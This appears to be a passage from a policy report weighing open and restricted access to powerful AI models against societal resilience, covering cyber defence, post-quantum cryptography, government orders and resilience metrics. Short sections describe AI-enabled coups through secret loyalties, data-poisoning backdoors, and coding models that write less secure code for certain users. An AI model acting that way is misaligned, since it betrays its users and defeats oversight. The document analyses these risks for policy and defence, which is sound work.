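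Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that the power to withdraw a model exists only in a developer's contract with its customers, and that the people Amodei worries about were never customers. That goes too far, since criminals also use hosted services and a developer that notices them can close their accounts. But the June order illustrates part of his point, because it cut off every honest customer, including the Americans it didn't cover, and had no effect on anyone using a downloaded model.

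Krikorian adds that open weights don't settle who controls an AI system either. The software around the model determines what it can reach, remember and do, and a company can lock that software even if the model is free. He compares the company's customers to farmers who own their tractors but find that the manufacturer still controls the software. The argument suits Mozilla, which promotes open software, but people who have tried to move years of records out of a supplier's system will recognise the problem.

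### What famines show about shared power

The best-known evidence that shared power protects people from a shock comes from famine. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Famine rarely threatens more than about a tenth of a population, so a government that wants to prevent one usually can, for example by paying people for temporary public work so they can buy food. Rulers seldom go hungry themselves, but elections and opposition parties give them a reason to act, and a free press tells them early where people are starving.

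India's history illustrates the claim. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed two to three million people, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947. During China's famine of 1958–61, which killed about 30 million people, no opposition party or independent newspaper could challenge the policies that caused it.

Critics dispute how absolute the rule is. The political scientist Olivier Rubin points to food crises under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders can say that deaths were comparatively few or that these democracies weren't functioning well. The second reply risks making the claim impossible to disprove, because any famine could be taken as proof that a democracy wasn't functioning well. Sen stressed that Indian democracy has done much less about everyday malnutrition,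 which kills people but gets little press coverage.

Even in a weaker form, Sen's finding is good evidence that shared political power makes a society more resilient, but it offers much less support for sharing tools. Indian villagers avoided famine because they could embarrass or remove a government that had grain, money and officials, and the government used those resources. Their protection didn't come from each having a grain store or a forecasting model. Their votes would have achieved little if the government had lacked the means to respond.

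Access to information still mattered, because a newspaper can only report hunger it has heard about. AI could help here. Seger and colleagues note that a chatbot can help people with little schooling write a formal complaint. If a chatbot helps a district show that its clinics have run out of medicine, and an official has to answer, access to AI has supported shared power. Famines also develop over months, which gives the press and voters time to act. When a cyberattack lasts only hours, public pressure can only work beforehand, by making the authorities prepare.

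### When a few people hold the strongest systems

Restricting access creates its own danger, because whoever is exempt gains an advantage over everybody else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, including soldiers and civil servants, but sufficiently capable AI could do their work. A head of state or of a company might then rely on AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could also build secret loyalties into these systems, or a small group could have exclusive access to exceptional abilities in weapons design, strategy or hacking.

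Their argument rests on scenarios, since nobody has carried out such a coup and today's systems couldn't replace an army. But the mechanism they describe closely resembles Buterin's, and it removes the same check that Mumford thought machines were removing. Their argument also gives a reason to care who holds a capability, even if every holder currently behaves well.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties that can check each other, rather than with everyone. They also want audits for hidden loyalties. A parliament, a court or a rival company that can use a comparable system is much harder to deceive or overpower. Anthropic's vetted programme, Project Glasswing, included about 200 organisations by June, but it did not disperse power in this way. They all used the model on terms that Anthropic set, so the company could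 have withdrawn it from all of them at once.

Anthropic now reviews applicants to its most restricted tier together with the American government. That may keep out bad applicants, but if the company and the administration agreed, they could also keep out a critic. The Stimson Center raises this worry about the events of June. The order followed a public clash between Anthropic and the government over military use of the company's models, so it could have served to discipline the company as well as to improve safety. Stimson doesn't show that it did. Its stronger point is that when officials give few reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether the motive is safety or discipline.

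Stimson also argues that governments waste time on access that they could spend repairing software. The Trump administration had proposed cutting the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect America's networks, by $700 million for 2027. The cut is a weakness, but nothing in Stimson's account suggests that the savings paid for the restrictions, and a government could both restrict a model and finance repairs. Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. Stimson predicted in June that an open model with the same risky abilities would appear within a year, and GLM-5.3 partly bore this out in August.

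Dependence on a few American companies also exposes other countries to orders from Washington. Stimson expects some governments to choose Chinese models instead, because they have seen Washington withhold American ones. That would protect them from American orders but make them dependent on Chinese suppliers.

### How wide diffusion can weaken a state

Giving everyone the strongest tools can undermine shared power, even though the danger from concentration seems to argue for doing so. Buterin warns that people who feel anyone could attack them accept a self-appointed protector who promises safety. Bostrom's proposal for mass surveillance is an extreme version of the same response.

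Winner describes an earlier example, a 1970s proposal to fuel nuclear reactors with plutonium, which thieves could use to build a bomb. Russell Ayres predicted that as plutonium spread, governments would face pressure to set aside the usual checks by courts and legislatures. Background checks, informers and wiretaps could then extend to ordinary citizens. France has used recycled plutonium in some of its reactors since the 1980s and is still a democracy. But it kept the material at a limited number of guarded sites, so it didn't need to watch the whole population.

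For a capability that lets one person cause a catastrophe, a narrow restriction on access may protect freedom better than general release, because a frightened public could demand much broader limits on civil liberties after the first attack. People who oppose all restriction on democratic grounds have to address this risk. The argument is much weaker for ordinary capabilities, such as writing spreadsheets or defacing a website, because the public is unlikely to give up civil liberties over their spread.

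Wide access could also weaken a state by overloading its offices. If AI helped ten times as many people file appeals with a benefits office, some would get money they were owed. But with the same number of staff, the office would take much longer to respond, and fraudsters could file appeals too. The state would then lose some of the capacity that made Sen's democracies effective. The remedy could be to give the office more staff or better software, which would complement access without restricting the public.

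### Many users of one model can fail together

Concentration can make society fragile even when nobody abuses the power it gives them. Suppose a hundred hospitals each rely on an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. On average, one hospital is without its system each day, whether the hospitals use separate systems or share one. If the systems are separate and fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million, and neighbouring hospitals can usually take the patients. If all the hospitals use the same system, they all lose it on about one day in a hundred, and no hospital has a neighbour with a working system to take its patients.

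A shared system may be better maintained than separate ones and so fail less often. If a hundred hospitals replace separate systems that each fail one day in a hundred with a shared system that fails one day in a thousand, the average number of failures falls tenfold, but all the hospitals lose the system together about once every three years. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well they cope without it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, disrupting airlines and hospitals on the same day.

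The June order caused a shared failure of this kind. The National Law Review reported that many companies had built the models into internal tools, sales platforms and services for customers, and advised them to look for hidden connections. A firm might not know that one of its programs sent requests to Fable 5, or that its software would automatically switch to the newest model. Most companies could presumably switch to one of Anthropic's weaker models after some repairs.

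Open weights protect users from all losing access at once, but not from sharing a flaw. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A weakness in an original model can pass to the models derived from it. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute found that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can plant a hidden backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger.

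The Manhattan Institute wants American companies to publish more open models, so it has a reason to stress the risks of Chinese ones. It reports that in a test by the consultancy Booz Allen, three of four Chinese coding models wrote less secure code when told the user worked for the American government. It also says there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. Openness doesn't seem to cause these weaknesses, because in a government test an open-weight model from OpenAI resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

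Krikorian advises developers to keep a second model ready and to store the information their systems accumulate in a form another model can read. The second model helps only if the same event can't disable both. The US government was also limiting who could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so a foreign company with contracts at both firms was less protected than it might have thought. An American order would not have cut off access to Kimi K3, but if Moonshot did train it on Fable's outputs, it may make some of the same mistakes.

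A proposal that relies on several models should state who trained them, which companies run them and which governments could stop them. Testing a backup model matters as much as having one, because a model that has never handled a hospital's records may fail when the hospital needs it. Small organisations could leave the testing to their suppliers, and hospitals that buy together could require it in the contract.

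## Building what access needs: rules, capacity and time

Most measures that complement access to AI can protect people and organizations without changing what any model can do or who may use it. A hospital, for example, can protect itself by testing a backup model. These measures are easy to neglect when people argue over a release, because the developer decides on the release, while thousands of hospitals, suppliers and ministries decide whether to adopt the measures.

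### Avoiding harm, defending against it and repairing it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that change what developers build or how far it spreads from adaptation, which reduces the expected harm from a capability while holding both of those fixed. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions, which reduces warming, and building sea walls, which limits the damage from the warming that still happens.

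Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI through five steps: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the attempt succeeds, and wider damage follows. Limits on access act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three by discouraging the attempt (avoidance), making it fail (defence) or containing the damage (remedy).

In their example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to get access to sensitive files. If the company makes weapons, the criminal might sell its designs to a foreign state. The table lists their measures for that company alongside similar ones for a hospital that criminals want to lock out of its records.

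| Kind of measure | Weapons maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make staff names and contact details harder to find; make punishment likely | Make punishment likely; refuse to pay ransoms, so that attacks earn less |
| Defence | Train staff and flag suspicious emails; let only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval | Require a second proof of identity at login; install updates promptly |
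| Remedy | Plant false documents among the real ones; give people with hands-on knowledge reasons not to work for the buyer | Keep offline backups and paper procedures; arrange for neighbouring hospitals to take patients |

The weapons maker can't make a stolen design secret again, so it depends mostly on defence. The hospital can recover nearly everything if its backups work, and should probably spend more on remedy than hospitals usually do. Remedy for a pandemic includes developing and distributing a vaccine, which takes far longer than restoring a database.

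To adapt, a society has to repeatedly identify and forecast risks, work out possible responses, carry out the best ones and measure whether they helped. The weapons maker might learn from a developer's tests that a new model writes flawless emails in its employees' languages, compare staff training with physical login keys, and buy the keys. It could then send its own fake emails to see whether fewer employees give anything away. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it is good at this cycle. This definition is narrower than the ability to withstand a shock, because a country can plan well and still have too few hospital beds.

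Societies often fail at the third step. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues blame such delays on a lack of shared understanding, on institutions without the money or skill to act, and on poor coordination between countries. AI makes delay more harmful. If one round of the cycle takes three years and stronger models spread every six months, each protection will be designed for a model that attackers stopped using long before. Some institutions have started early, though. Before AI that finds software flaws was widespread, the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H paid for work on protecting infrastructure from it.

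Bernardi and colleagues don't rank their measures or judge whether each would work, so the framework is better for noticing what a plan has left out than for choosing between plans. For example, if a proposal to release a model mentions only "better cyber defence", it leaves out what to do after a successful attack. They also recommend releasing models in stages to give society time to adapt, so they don't treat adaptation as a replacement for limits on access.

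### How long there is to prepare

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls that time an adaptation buffer, the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but the attackers can't do it yet. Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, agrees with advocates of strict control that a single AI-assisted attack could be catastrophic and that somebody will attempt one. But she disagrees with non-proliferation, the policy of trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading.

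Toner's reason is that regulators can aim at two targets. They may want to watch whatever system is currently the strongest. Training it takes enormous computing power, so only a few developers need watching. But to stop a beginner from attacking a power grid, they would have to control a fixed level of ability, and the cost of reproducing a given ability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

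A buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a capability and ends when that capability becomes widely available. Governments can lengthen it by forecasting earlier or by slightly delaying the spread. Suppose a developer's tests reveal a capability three months before launch, and open models match it six months after launch. Telling defenders about the tests immediately, rather than at launch, gives them nine months to prepare instead of six, without reducing any user's access.

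Forecasts can be wrong. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun, but the laboratory trial that summer found no clear advantage for novices with AI. Still, a false alarm of this kind wastes little if governments respond by stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring, which would be useful in any epidemic.

The more serious problem is a capability that arrives with no buffer. Toner mentions that somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. *Position* (Goemans, Dan Altman of Google DeepMind and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. A model can improve after its release because users give it more computing time for each problem, build better software around it, or combine it with restricted material such as secret data. Extra computing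 time brought a small open Qwen model level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built elaborate software around Anthropic's coding tool for a spying campaign. Anyone can copy such software once its design is known.

Goemans and colleagues accept that the underlying model still limits what these additions can achieve. Even so, measuring the buffer from one model's release to the next can overestimate it, because a lone programmer may end it early with such additions.

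Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who favour resilience over restriction, base their advice on the short lag between closed and open models. If controls can gain only a few months, they argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the urgent task is to prepare defenders for when open models have the same capabilities. They want trusted experts to use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products.

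Narayanan and Kapoor's precedent is the "fuzzer", a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download one, and fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person could match. Defenders funded much of their development and came to rely on them. Fuzzers are a good example of wide access helping defence, but defenders had years to learn them, and a fuzzer mostly reports crashes rather than breaking into a company's network. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the early internet was rough, with 15-year-olds able to take down leading shopping sites. A few years of disruption may be harder to tolerate when the victims are hospitals rather than shops.

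### Choosing whom to help first

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that on 27 August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months left to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Several of these companies sell the tools they want people to use to prepare. But GLM-5.3, the open model released that same month, nearly matched Anthropic's restricted model at building a browser attack, so the warning was hardly exaggerated for that skill.

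A warning like that is no use to a water company that doesn't know how to respond. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a quarantine, which delays the spread of a disease but doesn't cure it. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and many old people went without them, so a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended. Ee and Kraprayoon fear the same outcome if defenders simply wait during the months before a capability spreads. They propose a government-backed effort like Operation Warp Speed, with three parts they call triage, translation and distribution.

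Triage, or deciding whom to help first, can start with firms that many others rely on, such as companies that run security for small businesses, or with services whose failure would do the most damage, such as water, energy, transport and communications. These approaches can give opposite answers. For example, a security firm might look after 300 shops, each serving 500 people, while a water plant serves 200,000. If an attack closes the shops for a day, people lose 150,000 days of service in total. If it stops the plant for ten days, they lose two million, and a day without water is much worse than a day without a shop. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want planners to consider how long a service takes to recover as well as how many people use it.

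Many sectors depend on some of the same software. In the LiteLLM attack, criminals slipped malicious code into a package that many AI agents depend on and stole the login details of people who installed it. Security products can also be the weak point. The security firm Mandiant reported that the four flaws attackers used most in 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network, which include equipment meant to keep intruders out. Protecting one manufacturer of such devices may therefore help hospitals, ports and banks at the same time.

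Translation means turning a model into a tool that a particular kind of organisation can use safely. Hospital staff can't test an automatic patching system on the machines that keep patients alive. ARPA-H, the American health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair security flaws in hospital systems, and one team is building a simulated hospital to test them in. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that national laboratories test tools for power and water systems in a similar way, and that operators keep control of critical decisions until the tools have proved reliable. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, since security firms have little reason to develop products for small utilities that can hardly pay.

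Distribution is the last step, and it needs people. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for engineers to work temporarily inside hospitals and utilities, perhaps through a national service programme. They think banks and pension funds might contribute, because they lose money when the software they depend on fails.

The timetable is the weak part of the plan. GLM-5.3 came out two months after the essay, and nobody could have founded a national service for engineers in that time. Operation Warp Speed took about seven months from its launch to the first authorised vaccine, but it had billions of dollars and drew on decades of research. A government can list its most exposed water plants in weeks, but testing a new tool takes at least months and training a workforce takes years. The first buffer will therefore mostly go to triage, and the tools and engineers may be ready for later capabilities.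 This is a reason to start work on the tools and training before anybody knows which model will make them urgent.

### Cars, where the law came late

Altman and Pachocki compared what AI needs to seatbelts and traffic laws. The history of cars does show a society adapting to a dangerous technology that was already in wide use. Americans had been driving in large numbers for about half a century when Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act and the Highway Safety Act in 1966, which led to the first federal safety standards for new cars. Federal statistics give approximately these figures:

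| Year | Deaths on American roads | Deaths per 100 million miles driven |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,000 | 24 |
| 1961 | 36,000 | 4.9 |
| 1966 | 51,000 | 5.5 |
| 1980 | 51,000 | 3.4 |
| 2010 | 33,000 | 1.1 |

This history gives some support to both sides of the access debate. The death rate fell by about 77% in the 45 years before the acts and by about 80% in the 44 years after them, so a lot of adaptation happened without federal standards, through better roads, better cars, state laws and more experienced drivers. But the rate had started to rise in the early 1960s, and it fell by more than a third between 1966 and 1980. These totals can't separate the effect of the law from the effects of other changes. The federal road safety agency, which has an interest in the answer, estimated that vehicle safety technology saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, over half of them through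 seatbelts.

Seatbelts also show that having a protection is different from using it. Carmakers had to fit them from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore one. Use rose after states began to require it in 1984.

For harms of limited size, such as email fraud, the comparison with cars is reasonable. People will suffer losses, insurers and police will learn from them, and rules will follow. But the precedent is discouraging, because well over a million Americans had died on the roads by 1966.

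The comparison with cars fails for harms that nobody can undo. Society could learn from tens of thousands of crashes a year because each killed only a few people and left wreckage that engineers could study to make the next model safer. If a single release of a pathogen could kill millions, there might be no series of small accidents to learn from. A standard for new cars also reaches most of the traffic in a decade or two, because old cars wear out and manufacturers can recall faulty ones, but a downloaded AI model doesn't wear out and no one can recall it.

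### Cryptography, where the defence already existed

In late 2026, AI companies had a chance to prepare for a danger in advance. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had told the American government, were withholding their methods, and were strengthening their models' safeguards so that the models wouldn't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

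Defenders already had an alternative in the "post-quantum" standards that NIST, the American standards institute, published in 2024 to withstand future quantum computers. The two companies said that these standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to them in several years' time and will now do so in the first half of 2027.

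Secrecy is more useful here than for ordinary software flaws. Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, but a bank that replaces its encryption reveals nothing about what was wrong with the old kind, and its engineers don't need to know the attack to install the replacement. But because the companies didn't name the affected algorithms, outsiders can't check the claim or decide which of their systems to change first. Rival researchers also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies seem to accept this, since they note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

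Those who can move quickly will therefore benefit most from the delay. Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that an executive order had already moved the deadline for American federal systems from 2035 to 2030. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that British guidance asks large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035. An organisation that took until 2035 would need the methods to stay secret for about nine years, but in cybersecurity, open models have recently caught up with closed ones within months. Britain's cybersecurity chief, Richard Horne, has urged organisations with sensitive data to speed up.

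Part of the move to post-quantum encryption has already happened. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* cites a figure from the network company Cloudflare that this encryption protects 73% of the human traffic reaching its network. Most of the people using it probably never noticed, because the companies behind their browsers and websites made the change for them. Equipment with cryptography built into the hardware will take longer. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that the code a device uses to check its own software can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so some owners will have to replace the device.

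Delaying the switch to new encryption can also expose messages that people have already sent. The National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are storing encrypted data now to read once they are able to. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is that if data must stay secret for x years, the switch takes y years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in z years, some of the data is exposed whenever x + y is greater than z. For example, a clinic that must keep records secret for 20 years and needs four years to switch is already late even if attackers need another 15 years, because 20 + 4 is more than 15.

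The new quantum-safe standards aren't certain to stay secure either. On 30 November, Anthropic published theoretical work on the mathematics behind two of them. In its summary, quoted by ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the company says the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", the type of mathematics on which both standards rely. The NSA therefore wants new equipment to be able to change its cryptography again later. For a pump controller that will run for 20 years, that ability probably matters more than which algorithm it starts with.

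Few other dangerous capabilities have a finished standard that everyone can adopt for protection, as this one does. If a company found that its model could design a new pathogen, there would be no such standard, and most of the same people would still be unprotected after a six-month delay. Anyone who proposes a delay should be able to say what protection defenders will have by the end of it, and when they will finish installing it.

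### What governments require

The American approach in 2026 relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order directing agencies to develop secret tests of AI models' cyber skills. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to select those partners together with officials.

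The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or permit, but ten days later the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's strongest models. A developer could reasonably conclude that it has to consider the government's other powers as well as the voluntary process.

According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), earlier drafts gave the government 90 days, and the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Thirty days may be enough to measure what a model can do, but it is much too short for hospitals to install anything. The later period, when only trusted partners have the model, therefore matters more for protection. Whoever chooses the partners is in effect doing Ee and Kraprayoon's triage without published rules.

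Testing before release can't catch the improvements that users make afterwards. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what an attacker with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time, and repeat the tests when new techniques appear. A bad result can lead to tighter safeguards on a hosted model, but with open weights it can only serve as a warning to defenders.

The same order set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury. It is supposed to stop organisations from duplicating each other's searches, confirm that reported flaws are real, and help prioritise repairs and distribute patches. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes a narrower service that checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes the valid ones to the government's existing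 disclosure system.

Sorting reports is part of the bottleneck that Project Glasswing exposed, and volunteer maintainers would be glad to receive one checked report instead of five copies. But the clearinghouse doesn't employ maintainers or restart pumps. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government's promises were overblown, though they thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) predicts an early emphasis on banks, based on the Treasury's statements. Banks are an important target but also among the best-defended organisations, so triage based on unmet need would probably start elsewhere.

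Trump also ordered officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the strongest models where appropriate. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* notes that he didn't address whether these organizations have the staff to run the tools. The order itself provides no new money, and his administration wanted to cut the budget of the cybersecurity agency that is supposed to do much of the work.

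The EU's AI Act puts more duties on developers. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Models released under a free and open licence, with public weights, are exempt from most of the documentation. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

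These duties fit open models imperfectly. A developer can test a model before publishing its weights, but may never learn of an incident on somebody else's computer. Protection from theft hardly matters once the weights are free. People who modify a model also mostly escape the developer's duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, they usually count as the developer of a new model only if they use more than a third of the original's training computation, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The law therefore has most of its effect before publication, and afterwards other laws, such as those against hacking, have to deal with anyone who misuses the model.

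In biology, governments can place a check outside the AI model. An attacker who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence would usually order DNA from a company, which can compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan would require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders thoroughly. It would also have suppliers share information about suspicious customers, because someone could split an order among several firms.

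Suppliers' checks work the same way whether the customer learned biology from a chatbot, a textbook or a professor, and they still work if the chatbot's weights are public. But a rule tied to federal money doesn't bind private buyers, who may find a supplier that skips the checks cheaper and quicker. A law that applied to every supplier would close this gap within one country, though not abroad. Anyone planning to publish a capable biology model has a strong reason to want such a law, because it would also protect people from those who misuse the model.

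### Whether any of this is about AI

DNA screening, software updates, offline backups and spare hospital beds were sensible before capable AI existed. Critics of AI policy can fairly object that good resilience policy is the same with or without AI, and that AI only gives governments a fashionable reason to do what they should have done already. Narayanan and Kapoor see this overlap as an advantage, because a country that screens DNA orders benefits even if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated. That makes the spending easier to defend than a restriction on a model, which has no benefit if the danger was never real.

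Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds an economic reason to build resilience. He expects AI accidents and misuse to become a normal part of life, so countries will compete on AI's benefits net of the damage. A country that adopts AI later but handles incidents better could end up ahead of the pioneer. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to incidents, while another gains 80 and loses 10. The first nets 60 and the second 70. Jackson's scenarios and these numbers are hypothetical, but a finance ministry might pay for resilience on these grounds without being especially worried about catastrophe.

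The objection is right about most of the measures but wrong about their order and deadlines. Cheap AI agents can make small clinics worth attacking, and a migration planned for 2035 may have to happen by 2028. Governments that treat resilience as a general good, something to improve when the budget allows, will miss both changes.

Because everyone supports protections such as better hospital security, people who want to release a model are tempted to count them as part of the case for release even when nobody has paid for them. A promise to "invest in resilience" deserves weight only if it comes with a budget, somebody responsible and a deadline before the capability spreads.

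### Controls that outlast their reason

People who prefer resilience often fear that temporary restrictions will become permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI won't be the last powerful digital technology, so a government that gains the power to decide which models people may publish will find reasons to keep it. They are most suspicious of measures that aim to prevent a harm nobody has demonstrated, restrict people who haven't caused it, and bypass the normal legislative process. The June order to Anthropic arguably did all three, although it lasted less than three weeks. The voluntary tests are milder, but the order that created them has no expiry date.

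Their main precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of strong encryption, proposed guaranteed government access to private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible. One could find this reassuring, since the controls ended.

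To comply with U.S. export rules, companies built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into their products, and much of it remained after the government relaxed the rules. In 2015, about 15 years after that change, researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak encryption, in attacks known as FREAK and Logjam. Rules meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners had left Americans exposed too.

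A restriction is less likely to last too long if the rule-makers write down at the start what would end it. For a tool that finds software flaws, that could be the release of a comparable open model or the completion of a named list of repairs, whichever comes first. An extension would then need a new decision with published reasons. In the cryptography case, the restriction has a natural end, because the methods lose most of their value to attackers as organisations move to the new standards. A capability that could help someone start a pandemic remains dangerous until there is a defence, so regular review by people who neither sell the model nor enforce the restriction would suit it better than a fixed end date.

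Expiry dates can also be attached to rules that should last. A 2015 law gives American companies legal protection when they share information about cyberattacks with the government and each other. When Gold Eagle, a long-term clearinghouse, launched in July 2026, Mondaq noted that Congress had authorised the core of that protection only until 30 September, so companies had to decide whether to join with only eleven weeks of certain legal cover.

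## Checking afterwards whether society has become more resilient

When a rule expires, somebody has to decide whether to renew it, and an AI release that came with promises of protection deserves the same review. Both decisions need evidence about how well people withstand attacks and accidents. Developers mostly publish figures that are easy to count, such as users admitted and flaws found, but these can rise while protection gets worse. A hospital that signs up for a tool and never opens it still counts as a user. If a tool finds 500 flaws in a hospital's software and the supplier repairs none, the hospital is no safer. In Project Glasswing, the number of suspected flaws stayed far above the number of repairs.

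### What to count instead

Time to repair is a better measure, but an average of completed repairs leaves out flaws that are still open, as Anthropic's two-week figure probably did. If a hospital learns of ten flaws, fixes four in ten days each, and still has six open after 200 days, its average completed repair took ten days, but most of the flaws have been open for at least 200. Statisticians have standard methods for counting unfinished cases, and *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to use one in a trial of people repairing software with and without AI.

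Biolo and colleagues also plan to run hidden tests on each submitted repair to catch "fake fixes", which pass the visible tests but leave the flaw in place. They expected AI to speed up repairs and produce more fake ones. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, the average time fell from 15.6 minutes to 13.8 with AI. The hidden tests caught two fake fixes among 16 attempts by hand and none among 16 with AI. The result on fake fixes is the opposite of what they expected, but the pilot was far too small to settle the question.

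The share of systems updated within a fixed period, such as 14 days after a patch comes out, shows whether a repair has reached the people it should protect. This share needs some weighting by importance, because a hospital that updates 95% of its machines but not the server with its patient records is still poorly protected.

Losses per attack can mislead if nobody counts the attacks. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts on a country's hospitals in a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $10 million. After an AI model is released, they make 300 attempts in a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $800,000. The success rate and the loss per successful attack have both fallen, but the total loss has risen to $12 million.

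Measures of recovery speed should account for partial service. A hospital that drops to 20% of its normal work for two days loses 1.6 days of care, while one that runs at 70% for ten days loses three, even though its worst day was much better. The last measure is how well staff perform when the AI tool is unavailable. Ordinary records rarely include this, so measuring it usually requires drills.

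### From a concept to an indicator

Some of these figures are available only after a shock, but a government may have to judge its defences beforehand. The two-step *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, which four researchers presented in September 2025, adapts a method that disaster planners use.

In the first step, the assessors choose a threat and a population, usually a country, and identify the underlying conditions that would affect the outcome. They sort these conditions into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, such as heavy reliance on online services. Coping capacity covers what people can use immediately after a shock, such as emergency teams and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security specialists and changing institutions.

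In the second step, the assessors choose a measurable indicator for each condition. The researchers tried this on Australia. For the threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks, one condition that should limit the damage is sound security practice across government, which is part of adaptive capacity. The indicator is the share of government entities that meet the required security practices. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, put it at 15% for 2024.

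The researchers had no baseline for how much compliance is enough, so it is unclear how alarming the 15% figure is. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index, so an assessor could call the country either a model or a failure. The 15% figure would be more useful if the measurement were repeated. If compliance rose faster in agencies that had received an AI tool than in similar agencies still waiting for one, and the required practices stayed the same, that would be some evidence that access had helped.

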